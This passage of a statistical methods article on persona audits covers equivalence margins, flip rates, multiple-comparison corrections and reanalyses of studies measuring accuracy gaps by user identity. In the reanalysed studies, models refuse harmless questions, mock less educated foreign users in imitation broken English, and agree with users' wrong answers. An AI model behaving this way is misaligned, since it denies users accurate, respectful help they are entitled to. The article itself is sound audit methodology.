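|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 1.0 | No gap detected; any gap is within the margin |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.0 | A gap exists but is within the margin |
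| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | A gap exists; equivalence not shown |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Undetermined |

A gap can therefore be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points and its equivalence margin was 10 points, so all four models counted as performing equivalently in the two languages. The test cannot determine whether 4.8 points is negligible, which is a matter of judgment.

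### Who chooses the margin

In drug testing, regulators often set the margin. Tomek and colleagues note that two drugs count as bioequivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In other medical research, the margin can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm pain scale, on which patients with back pain start to report feeling "slightly better" after a change of 9 mm.

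Persona audits have no comparable standard, and margins in neighboring research vary widely. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tested a detector of fake audio with a margin of 2 points and 99% intervals. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points, because its strongest models were 30 to 48 points ahead of the next tier, and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7. *NOLLI* used 10 points because that was the tolerance of its own difficulty bands. The reasons for the last two margins concern the spread of models and the design of a benchmark, not how much a wrong answer harms a user.

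When nothing else determines the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher can reliably detect within their budget. With 1,000 questions and a flip rate of 10%, the margin would be 2.9 percentage points. This is risky when a company audits its own model, because a smaller budget leads to a more lenient margin. Lakens answers that a very wide margin makes a weak study easy to recognize, and that a result within such a margin does not show that the effect is meaningless for everyone.

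A better starting point is what the gap means for users. A gap of 1 point means one fewer correct answer per hundred questions. A drop of that size increases errors by a tenth if accuracy starts at 90%, but doubles them if it starts at 99%. A fixed margin in percentage points therefore allows a larger relative increase in errors as models improve. An easy benchmark also makes the test easier to pass, since a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to differ between personas.

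Young and Matthews (2026) ran into the same problem in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They gave models medical cases in which only the patient's race and sex changed, and compared the models' pain ratings and opioid decisions. They ran 17 model configurations on one set of 50 cases. Nine of these configurations offered the White male reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so equivalence on that decision was less informative.

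Their way of reporting equivalence would suit persona audits too, because readers who disagree with the chosen margin can apply their own. Their margin for pain ratings was 1 point on a 0 to 10 scale, half the change that matters clinically, which they acknowledge is generous. They therefore also reported the smallest margin that would have covered every difference. On the 50 cases, it was 0.253 points for pain ratings but 16.3 percentage points for the decision to offer an opioid.

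The auditor should set the margin before seeing any results, because a margin chosen afterward can always be made wide enough for the model to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that call software tools, adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and does not treat 7 points as an established threshold.

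### Putting a limit on the flip rate

An equivalence test on the gap supports approximate average invariance but not question-level invariance, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. To support question-level invariance, the auditor needs an upper limit on the flip rate.

If no question flips, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the flip rate. With a true flip rate d, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent questions is (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when d is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no flips in 1,000 questions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.3%. The gap cannot be larger than the flip rate, so 300 questions without a flip are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the gap is within about 1 percentage point.

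Such clean results are unusual, since most models sometimes change their answers between identical runs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave six models the same sixteen medical cases and compared their yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs differed on 2.5% to 23.7% of decisions, depending on the model. At temperature zero, three of the four models on the researchers' own hardware made the same decisions in every run, while a model hosted by an outside company still differed between runs on 2.3% of decisions.

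When reruns disagree, the auditor has to subtract the average of both personas' rerun rates from the flip rate, as in the previous section, because subtracting A's rerun rate alone can hide an effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time for A and 90% of the time for B. Two runs under A disagree 48% of the time, two runs under B disagree 18% of the time, and a run under A disagrees with a run under B 42% of the time. This flip rate of 42% is 6 points below A's rerun rate, so the persona seems to make the model more consistent, even though it changes accuracy by 30 points. The average of the two rerun rates is 33%, and the flip rate is 9 points above it.

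### Eighteen personas make 153 pairs

Audits usually compare more than two personas. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 18, each with one trait, such as "Muslim", "unemployed" or "senior citizen". That makes 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. If the persona has no effect, testing every pair at the 5% level still produces between seven and eight significant gaps on average, and the chance of at least one is about 90%.

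The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 153 gaps needs a p-value below 0.00033. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but detecting a given gap takes about 2.5 times as many questions. For a 1-point gap at a flip rate of 5%, the number rises from 3,900 to 9,800. Holm's method gives the same 5% limit and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/153, the next smallest with 0.05/152, and so on until a p-value is not below its threshold.

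The correction has to count every comparison the auditor could have reported. In the reanalysis of nine models' MMLU scores, Chandrahas tested the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking. He corrected for all 36 pairs because the scores had determined which models were neighbors. After this correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

Comparing each persona only with a run that has no biography cuts the number of tests from 153 to 18, and the number of questions needed rises 1.9 times instead of 2.5. But all 18 gaps then share the same baseline. If the model happens to score low on that run, every persona appears to do better than no persona, and 18 gaps in the same direction look like much stronger evidence than they are.

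The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, usually to 5%. It suits a first screening, after which the auditor can retest the suspicious pairs on new questions. Holm's method is better when even one false accusation would do damage.

The result also depends on which tests the auditor groups together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between a reference patient and patients of other races or sexes. No difference remained significant when they controlled the false discovery rate across the whole study. When they instead applied Holm's method separately to each group of seven comparisons, six differences remained significant, and all six were higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients. Either grouping is acceptable, but an auditor who decides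 after seeing the results can pick the grouping that gives the conclusion they prefer.

A single overall test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor can use Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two personas, or extend the earlier permutation test by shuffling all 18 persona labels within each question and counting how often the shuffled scores are at least as spread out as the real ones. A significant result indicates that accuracy differs for at least one persona, but doesn't show which. An overall test can also miss an effect on one persona when the other 17 score alike.

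To claim that all 153 gaps lie within 1 point, the auditor needs every pair to pass its equivalence test. Each test can use the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, because if any gap really were larger than the margin, its own test would pass at most 5% of the time. However, the largest of 153 observed gaps will be well above zero even for an invariant model, so passing every test takes more questions than passing one. At a flip rate of 10%, 80% power takes about 21,600 questions per persona for all 153 pairs, compared with 8,600 for one pair.

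People also have more than one trait. Zhang, Chen and colleagues drew their 18 identities from six categories: three levels of education, four religions, three races, two employment statuses, three ages and three genders. Choosing one from each category gives 648 combinations and more than 209,000 pairs to compare. Testing traits one at a time is not a reliable substitute, because Vijjini and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's performance for a combined identity could differ significantly from its performance for each of its parts.

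In data about real people, some combinations of traits are too rare to study. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) note in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that in a widely used census dataset, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. With simulated personas, an auditor can ask every question under every combination, but 1,000 questions under 648 combinations take 648,000 model calls. The auditor can instead ask each question under a few randomly chosen combinations and estimate the average effect of each trait. This takes far fewer calls but reveals little about any particular combination.

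### Measures of spread are never zero

Another way to avoid 153 tests is to summarize how much accuracy varies across personas. Vijjini and colleagues use the population standard deviation of the personas' scores, which they call personalization bias. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the same name for the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

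Both measures are above zero even for an invariant model, because randomness in the answers alone makes the scores differ. Suppose an auditor asks 817 questions under 18 personas, the persona has no effect, and two runs of the same prompt disagree on 5% of questions. The difference between two runs then has an average variance of 0.05 per question. Each run contributes half of this, so a single answer has an average variance of 0.025. The standard error of each persona's score is √(0.025/817), or 0.55 points. For 18 scores, the expected mean absolute deviation is 0.55 × √(2/π) × √(17/18), or about 0.43 points. Vijjini and colleagues' version would give about 0.53. The best and worst personas would differ by about 2 points on average, which could easily be mistaken for a persona effect.

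Asking more questions or collecting repeated answers lowers this noise floor, but adding personas does not. Ten answers per question would lower it from 0.43 to 0.14 points. The floor also rises slightly with the number of personas. At the same rerun rate, it is 0.31 points for a category with two identities and 0.38 for one with four, so religion could appear to matter more than employment status purely by chance.

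Lum and colleagues prove that the mean absolute deviation and the variance overstate real differences between groups, and their simulations show the same for four other common measures. They correct the variance exactly by subtracting the average squared standard error of the groups' scores. In the census data, a classifier's true positive rate seemed to differ significantly by race and age, but after a correction for noise the difference could have been zero.

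The ordinary standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is right for the groups Lum and colleagues studied, which were made up of different people, but it is too large for a persona audit. Personas share the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out and only randomness remains. With 80% accuracy on 817 questions, the ordinary formula gives 1.40 points, while randomness alone accounts for 0.55. Suppose the 18 scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Subtracting 0.55² from 1.2² and taking the square root gives a real standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Subtracting 1.40² would give a negative number, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the scores don't differ beyond chance. For claims about questions outside the benchmark, the auditor should replace half the rerun rate in the calculation with half the average flip rate between personas.

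Bootstrap confidence intervals need a second correction because resampling adds noise to data that already contain it. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with equally accurate groups, 95% intervals with only the first correction never contained the true value, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

The mean absolute deviation has no equally simple correction, but the auditor can simulate its floor, for example by running a single persona 18 times, treating the runs as 18 personas and calculating the same measure. Independent sources of spread add up as squares, so subtracting the floor directly would remove too much. If the observed value is 0.86 and the floor is 0.43, the real spread is roughly √(0.86² − 0.43²), or 0.74.

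Readers cannot calculate the floor without a rerun rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report values from 0.86 to 1.50 on *TruthfulQA* but no rerun baseline, and chance alone would produce 0.86 if reruns disagreed on 20% of questions. The values fell to between 0.15 and 0.35 when they removed irrelevant identity information from the prompts. This comparison is a rough substitute for a rerun baseline, and it suggests that most of the original spread was not random.

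### One biography per group is a sample of one

So far each persona has been a fixed piece of text. But an auditor who writes one biography of a retired nurse and one of a young engineer usually wants to draw conclusions about older and younger users. Each biography is one of many that could have represented its group, and a different one would have given a somewhat different score.

Suppose a model's true accuracy varies across biographies of the same group with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one biography per group, the gap between two groups has a standard error of at least √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and asking more questions can't bring it below that. With twenty biographies per group, the minimum falls to 2.8/√20, or 0.63 points. To detect a 1-point gap with 80% power, an auditor needs about 63 biographies per group, even with unlimited questions.

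Psychologists have known about this problem since 1973, when Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells Clark's illustration, which goes back to Coleman (1964). An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and finds a significant difference between the two. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people on the same words would not help. In a persona audit, the biographies correspond to the words and the questions to the people.

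In one condition of Young and Matthews's study, only the patient's name indicated race and sex, and each group had two names. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one White man's name. The other groups' pain ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than those for "Greg Baker" but only 0.010 points higher than those for "Todd Walsh". If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the name's effect would have looked like an effect of race and sex.

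The calculation assumes 2 points, but the real figure may be smaller. *Biases in the Blind Spot* generated the wordings for each of nine traits three times and measured their effect on a model's hiring decisions at temperature zero. The three estimates for each trait had an average standard deviation of 0.64 points. The variation may differ for factual questions, so an auditor should estimate it in a pilot with several biographies per group.

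Twenty biographies in the same style still represent only one way of conveying an identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that sources of the same kind of cue, such as different lists of names, had very similar effects on a model's responses, with an average correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B. But different kinds of cue for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. For GPT-5.2, the spread between kinds of cue was 5 to 18 times as large as the variation between runs.

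An auditor can use more biographies without making more model calls. In the second part of their study, Young and Matthews rotated ten names per group across the 50 cases, so each case needed only one name per group. Similarly, an auditor with 1,000 questions and twenty biographies per group can use each biography for 50 questions.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can account for the choice of both questions and biographies in one analysis. In a persona audit, it would typically describe the log-odds of a correct answer as an overall level plus effects of the group, the question and the biography. The model estimates each group effect separately, as a fixed effect, and treats the question and biography effects as random, meaning they are draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates. The standard error of the difference between groups then includes the variation between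 biographies.

The statistical model also needs a random slope, which lets the persona's effect vary between questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code without random slopes, but advises adding them where an effect may vary within items, unless the software fails to find a stable solution. If a persona lowers accuracy only on questions about nuclear physics, a model without a random slope assumes the effect is the same for every question, so its standard error is too small for conclusions about questions in general.

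Some analysts would make the 18 personas random effects as well. The model then pulls extreme scores toward the average, more strongly when the data are noisy, which reduces false alarms without the need to correct 153 pairwise tests. It also estimates the real spread between personas separately from the noise. But it does not guarantee a limit on the false positive rate, and it assumes that the personas are a random sample from a larger population. That is doubtful for identities such as Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and Christian, which an auditor chooses because they matter in themselves. Fixed effects for groups and random effects for biographies fit better, but they require several biographies per group, because with only one the model cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the biography.

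## Experiments that state the user's profile in the prompt

Stating the user's profile in the prompt lets an auditor control exactly what information the model has about the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first released their experiment with such profiles in June 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are several generations old, so its scores don't describe current models. The experiment is still useful because the researchers published enough figures for a reader to check how much each accuracy gap depends on the statistical test and on the wording of the biography.

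### Education, English and country

The questions were the 817 in *TruthfulQA* and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. All were multiple choice, and a system prompt instructed the model to reply with only one of the answer choices. The control condition had no biography.

The main experiment used four invented people who differed in education and English proficiency: a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, Jimmy from a small town in Texas, and Alexei from a Russian village. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for Jimmy, Alexei and the astrophysicist than in the control condition. On SciQ, Claude's drop in accuracy for Jimmy and Alexei was significant at the 1% level. Llama's drop was significant only for Alexei, and only at the 10% level, and GPT-4's small drops were not significant.

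*TruthfulQA* contains 437 adversarial questions, which target a model's weaknesses in truthfulness, and 380 others. For GPT-4 and Llama, the drop in accuracy for less educated users was significant only on the adversarial questions. This is consistent with the idea that models repeat misconceptions associated with the user's profile. But each subset is small enough that a test could miss a gap of several points, and Claude's accuracy followed the same pattern on both subsets.

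A further experiment varied the user's country. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the biographies of highly educated users from those of real PhD students on the web, and generated and edited the biographies of less educated users. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name. The researchers also wrote matched pairs, in which a highly educated and a less educated user had the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on SciQ, with the male version before the slash and the female version after it.

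| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated, US | 96.0 / 95.8 | 95.2 / 95.0 | 89.1 / 90.2 |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.5 / 96.1 | 92.9 / 91.3 | 89.7 / 89.3 |
| Highly educated, China | 95.9 / 96.1 | 95.7 / 95.3 | 90.3 / 90.8 |
| Less educated, US | 94.1 / 93.7 | 92.3 / 91.6 | 75.4 / 75.4 |
| Less educated, Iran | 93.6 / 93.1 | 79.8 / 80.1 | 74.8 / 76.7 |
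| Less educated, China | 94.1 / 93.9 | 84.8 / 82.8 | 73.7 / 74.1 |
| Matched pair, highly educated, US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Matched pair, less educated, US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Matched pair, highly educated, Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Matched pair, less educated, Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell furthest, from 95.6% with no biography to 69.3% for the less educated Iranian in the matched pairs. Neither less education nor being Iranian had this effect alone. In these pairs, less education lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for the American and 25.5 points for the Iranian, while accuracy was slightly higher for the highly educated Iranian than for the highly educated American.

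On *TruthfulQA*, models scored higher with some personas than with no biography. Claude scored 78.2% with no biography, but 82.2% for the highly educated Chinese man and 81.0% for the highly educated Chinese woman. Llama scored 44.1% with no biography and about 50% for two of the less educated Iranian users, its best results on that benchmark. The description that lowered Claude's accuracy the most therefore raised Llama's. GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly by country among highly educated users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that all three models systematically underperform for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the US. The scores support this conclusion fairly well for Claude, but only for some biographies and benchmarks for GPT-4 and Llama.

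### Refusals and condescension

Claude refused 3.6% of questions when the prompt included no biography and 10.9% when the biography described a foreign, less educated user. Its refusal rate for the other types of user was between 3.0% and 3.8%. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less often with a biography than without one.

Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so any drop is the sum of extra refusals and extra wrong answers. Claude's accuracy was about 11 points below the control, averaged over both benchmarks and the five foreign, less educated users with published scores. Its refusal rate was 7.3 points higher for such users than for the control. Refusals therefore account for roughly two thirds of the drop, although the refusal figure covers a slightly different set of biographies. The rest came from wrong answers, so refusing less often would not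 have closed the gap by itself.

The topics that Claude declined to discuss with less educated users from Iran or Russia included nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and classed 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users as condescending, patronizing or mocking, against less than 1% for highly educated users. In some of these, the response was written in the voice of a villager who knew nothing about money, which suggests leakage of the user's identity more than deliberate withholding of information. Other mocking responses were correct, so an audit of accuracy alone would count them as successes. One of these told the user "A bar graph, Alexei" and continued in imitation broken English.

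### Checking the statistics

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared each persona with the control using a chi-square test. This test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions, so it ignores the pairing that usually makes a persona audit more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to detect losses of accuracy in a model. That test would also have suited these data, but readers cannot apply it to the published totals.

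The results tables mark differences at three levels: p below 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The researchers mention no correction for multiple comparisons in the November 2025 version. The tables contain 96 comparisons with the control, so if no persona had any effect, about ten would fall below 0.1 by chance and about one below 0.01. Instead, 46 fell below 0.1, seven of them in the persona's favor, and 33 fell below 0.01, which multiple testing cannot explain. Claude's drops of 11 to 26 points on SciQ for less educated Iranian and Chinese users would survive any reasonable correction. An isolated result at the 10% level, such as Llama's 3.2-point drop on TruthfulQA for the highly educated American woman, is what chance would produce among 96 comparisons.

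The researchers also seem to have counted repeated runs as separate answers. GPT-4's score on SciQ fell from 96.17% with no biography to 94.10% for the less educated American man, with a reported p-value below 0.01. A chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.03 with 1,000 answers in each condition, but about 0.004 if four runs of the control count as 4,000 answers. The chart of the main results does combine four runs. Pooling repeated runs can make the standard error too small, while ignoring the pairing usually makes it too large. Readers can't tell which error is bigger without the results for each question.

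At least one claim is hard to reproduce from the published scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that Claude did significantly worse for less educated women than for less educated men on both benchmarks, with p below 0.005. On SciQ, Claude's scores average 85.6% for the men and 84.8% for the women. A chi-square test with 3,000 answers for each sex gives a p-value of about 0.4. A paired test or many more runs could produce a lower value, but the 0.8-point difference was also measured with only one man's name and one woman's name per country.

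GPT-4's non-significant results need to be interpreted as carefully as the significant ones. In the matched pairs, it scored 95.4% for the less educated Iranian user, 0.8 points below the control. With 1,000 answers on each side, the unpaired 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.5 to +1.0 points. A drop of 2.5 points would raise GPT-4's error rate from 3.8% to 6.3%, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a two-thirds increase in errors. A paired test might still have been inconclusive. A net loss of eight questions is significant at the 5% level in McNemar's exact test only if at most 12 questions change between correct and incorrect, and GPT-4 may well have changed more answers than that between identical runs.

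### Two sets of highly educated Americans

Llama answered 89.1% and 90.2% of SciQ questions correctly for the two Americans with biographies adapted from real students, but 67.4% for the highly educated American in the matched pairs. All three users are highly educated, so education doesn't explain this gap of more than 20 points. The gap is also far larger than any effect of education on Llama's accuracy within the matched pairs, where Llama scored 6.8 points higher for the less educated American than for the highly educated one.

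The difference also undermines the comparison by education in the country experiment. Llama scored 89% to 91% for all six highly educated users and 74% to 77% for all six less educated ones. However, the highly educated users' biographies came from real people's websites, while a language model wrote the others, so the groups differed in more than education. Generated text does not always hurt Llama, since the four invented people in the main experiment caused only small drops on SciQ. Something in the later biographies, or in how the researchers ran them, was different.

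The control scores are identical in all three tables, so the researchers probably ran the control once and reused it. If the prompt format, the software or the method of reading Llama's answers changed between batches, every persona in a later batch would appear to lose accuracy, regardless of its biography. Rerunning the control with each batch would be an easy way to rule this out.

GPT-4's results show a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the country experiment, its six scores for less educated users ranged from 93.1% to 94.1%, and its six scores for highly educated users ranged from 95.8% to 96.5%. This gap did not appear in the matched pairs, where GPT-4 scored 96.2% for the less educated American and 95.4% for the highly educated one. The earlier drop may have come from the style or content of the generated biographies rather than the stated level of education.

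In both experiments, Claude scored lower for less educated Iranians than for the control, by about 16 to 26 points. The matched pairs are the best evidence that education itself mattered, because hobbies and language hardly changed within a pair. But each cell of the design contains only one biography, and asking more questions can't make up for that, as the previous section explained.

### One-line identities

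Vijjini and colleagues avoided much of the wording problem by replacing the biography with a single sentence, such as "I am a Muslim person", which contains no dialect or mention of hobbies. Each sentence stated one of 31 identities, covering disability, religion, race, gender, political affiliation, age and sexuality.

The direction of the effect depended on the model. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 was less accurate for most identities than with no identity, while GPT-4o was more accurate. Mixtral 8x7B was less accurate for every identity. Some of the errors were refusals with no sensible basis. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to tell a minor how many of 80 votes the loser of a class election had received, citing illegal or harmful activities and age restrictions on elections. When Vijjini and colleagues gave users between two and ten identities at once,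 accuracy fell gradually as the number of identities grew.

Their headline scores for personalization bias, which range from 1.63 to 4.76 for large open models, combine the spread in accuracy with the spread in safety, which they measured by how often a model refused harmful requests. For accuracy alone, the spread on MMLU was 1.45 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.63 for a version of Mistral 7B. The MMLU sample had only 285 questions. If reruns disagreed on 20% of them, chance would produce a spread of about 1.1 points even after averaging three runs.

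Vijjini and colleagues checked one result against reruns. They ran GPT-3.5 three times on MMLU without an identity, which gave a confidence interval of 69.59% ± 2.4 points, and found that 12 of the 31 identities fell outside it. They took this as evidence of significant variation. But they ran each identity only once, and a single run varies more than a mean of three, so the interval is too narrow. The interval for one new run should be twice as wide, about ±4.8 points. Assuming a 95% interval, chance alone would put between five and ten of the 31 identities outside ±2.4, depending on the formula they used, so 12 is only slightly more than chance might produce.

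GPT-3.5's accuracy was lower for most identities, possibly because stating any identity at all does reduce it. The ranking of identities by accuracy is much less certain. Vijjini and colleagues note that "man", "straight" and "African" tended to score lowest in their categories on both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Agreement between two benchmarks is better evidence than either alone, but running each identity a second time would have tested the ranking more directly.

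### When accuracy changes and internal knowledge does not

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether a persona affects a model's knowledge or only its answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 *TruthfulQA* questions, under 18 stated identities. Accuracy differed between identities by up to 3.8 points and was generally lower than with no stated identity.

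They report no reruns of the same prompt. They fixed the random seed, which makes the experiment repeatable, but chance still affects the comparison because a different prompt leads the model to different random choices. If the identities had no effect and reruns disagreed on about 17% of questions, 18 scores would still span 3.8 points on average. That rate of disagreement is high for a two-option test, so the identities probably cause some of the variation, but only a rerun could show how much.

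To measure knowledge separately, Zhang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish true answers from false ones. The probes read the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Probes on the ten best heads had an average accuracy of 86% to 87% for every identity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that identity changes which answer the model expresses but leaves its factual knowledge intact.

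The probes provide evidence against one explanation of an accuracy gap, that mentioning an identity makes the relevant facts inaccessible inside the model. They don't show that the model uses this information when it answers, because a probe learns from labeled examples which patterns go with true answers, and the model may never use those patterns. A steady average also doesn't rule out changes on individual questions, since these can cancel out.

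Comparing the two spreads directly is also risky. Zhang and colleagues contrast a relative variation of 0.33% in the probes' accuracy with 1.12% in the model's answers. Averaging over ten heads reduces noise in the probe score, but each identity's answers came from one run, so part of the difference could come from the averaging. Even if the model's knowledge is perfectly stable, its answers might change because it defers to the user, because it misreads the question in light of the identity, or because two options were nearly tied.

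### Newer models

The same experiments included two models released in 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On 2,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, the mean absolute deviation between identities was 4.48 points for gpt-oss-20B, compared with 0.52 for Qwen3-8B and 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B. Chance could explain the Llama value if reruns disagreed on about 10% of questions, but it cannot explain the gpt-oss-20B value. Even a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would produce a deviation of only about 0.8 points on 2,500 questions.

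An instruction not to use or assume the user's identity reduced the deviation for gpt-oss-20B to 0.61 points, so the identity line clearly contributed to the deviation, but how it did so is less clear. The model reasons at length before answering, and Zhang and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. If some identities led to longer reasoning, the model could have reached the limit before giving an answer. An auditor could check this by counting unfinished responses for each identity.

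Zhang and colleagues also tested phrases from real chatbot conversations. Adding "I was born in 1985" changed Llama's accuracy on *TruthfulQA* by 2.1 points, more than "As a father" (0.9) or "I am interning at a company" (0.8). There is no obvious reason why a birth year should matter most. Without a rerun baseline, the simplest reading is that any added sentence can shift accuracy by a point or two.

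In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent commercial models with much fuller profiles. Each profile had ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference, none of which helped to answer the question. The user might be a 28-year-old culinary professional in New York, for example. The researchers reworded questions from GSM8K, MMLU and CSQA, a test of common sense, to sound like requests from a user, so "What are the causes of the French Revolution?" became "I want to know about the causes of the French Revolution".

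Adding the profile reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by up to 4.3%. Models newer than those of 2024 therefore still show the drop, at least these smaller and cheaper members of each family. If the figure is in percentage points and 10% of answers flip, detecting a drop of that size reliably takes about 420 questions per benchmark. Because 4.3% is the largest of several drops, it probably overstates the typical one. The profiles mix identity with mood, health and opinions, so the result concerns irrelevant personal information in general and can't be attributed to any one trait.

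Wang and colleagues report a much larger figure in their summary, an average degradation of 45.9% from irrelevant personalization. This figure comes from a judge model that scored how often responses needlessly brought in personal details, not whether they were accurate. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly defined gross domestic product for a retired police officer, then added an unnecessary comparison to a city's crime statistics. On this measure, Haiku scored 12 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 97, so models differ far more in how much they mention the user than the accuracy results suggest.

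### A persona combined with a wrong suggestion

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, mainly studied advice and debate, which have no answer key. As a control, they gave nine models 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions from MMLU-Pro. They recorded each model's accuracy on the bare questions, then added a statement that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer, either alone or with a persona of 100 to 150 words.

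On these questions, the user's stated belief affected the models' answers far more than the persona did. The wrong suggestion alone reduced accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding the persona brought the drops to 15 and 16 points. Most models agreed with the wrong answer about equally often in both conditions, but Mistral Small 3.2 agreed less often on law questions when the prompt included the persona (57.2%, compared with 67.8% without it).

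This is limited evidence of invariance. Kelley and Riedl never tested a persona without the wrong suggestion, so their experiment cannot show whether a persona changes accuracy on an ordinary question. They also drew personas at random from a pool of 500, in which traits such as education, personality and intelligence were assigned independently at random. If a model did better for users with one trait and worse for users with its opposite, the effects would cancel out in the average. Their chi-square tests also had limited power. With 500 questions and an agreement rate near 50%, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

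### Separating the trait from the text

Stating a profile in the prompt while keeping the question, model and settings the same isolates the effect of the added text. If accuracy changes by more than it does between reruns, the text caused the change. Causation is harder to establish from observational data on real users, because people with different backgrounds also ask different questions.

The design does not isolate the trait that the text describes. A biography of a less educated Iranian also contains a name, hobbies, a writing style and about a hundred extra words, any of which might affect accuracy. Matched pairs rule out some of these alternatives. Another useful control is an unrelated passage of the same length. In the debate part of their study, Kelley and Riedl gave Qwen3 235B a 136-word description of Washington, DC in place of a persona. The passage made no significant difference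 to how open the model was to the user's opinion, while one or two sentences of demographic facts made it considerably more open. They did not run this control for accuracy, but the same reasoning would apply. If a paragraph about Washington lowers accuracy as much as a paragraph about Alexei, his background is not the cause.

Experiments with stated profiles also can't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely give a biography before asking a question, and that the biographies they generated for the study were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effects. They consider assistants with memory the closest real equivalent. Zhang and colleagues add that implied profiles may also affect answers, and removing every stated profile from the prompt would not remove those.

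## Experiments in which the user's language or history carries the profile

People have no reason to mention their age or schooling when they ask a chatbot whether a jacket is machine washable, but every conversation is in some dialect, as Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. Earlier messages can reveal more about the user. According to the literature review in Kearney, Binns and Gal's *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), researchers have found signs of an author's age and gender in models' internal activations when the models read social media posts and online reviews.

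### Rewording a question can change it

An auditor can state a profile in the text around a question and leave the question unchanged, but to imply a profile through language, the auditor has to rewrite the question, which may make it harder or change its meaning. When Harvey and colleagues added typing errors to a question about OLED televisions, "OLED" became "Olde", and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus replied that such televisions are known for their vintage look.

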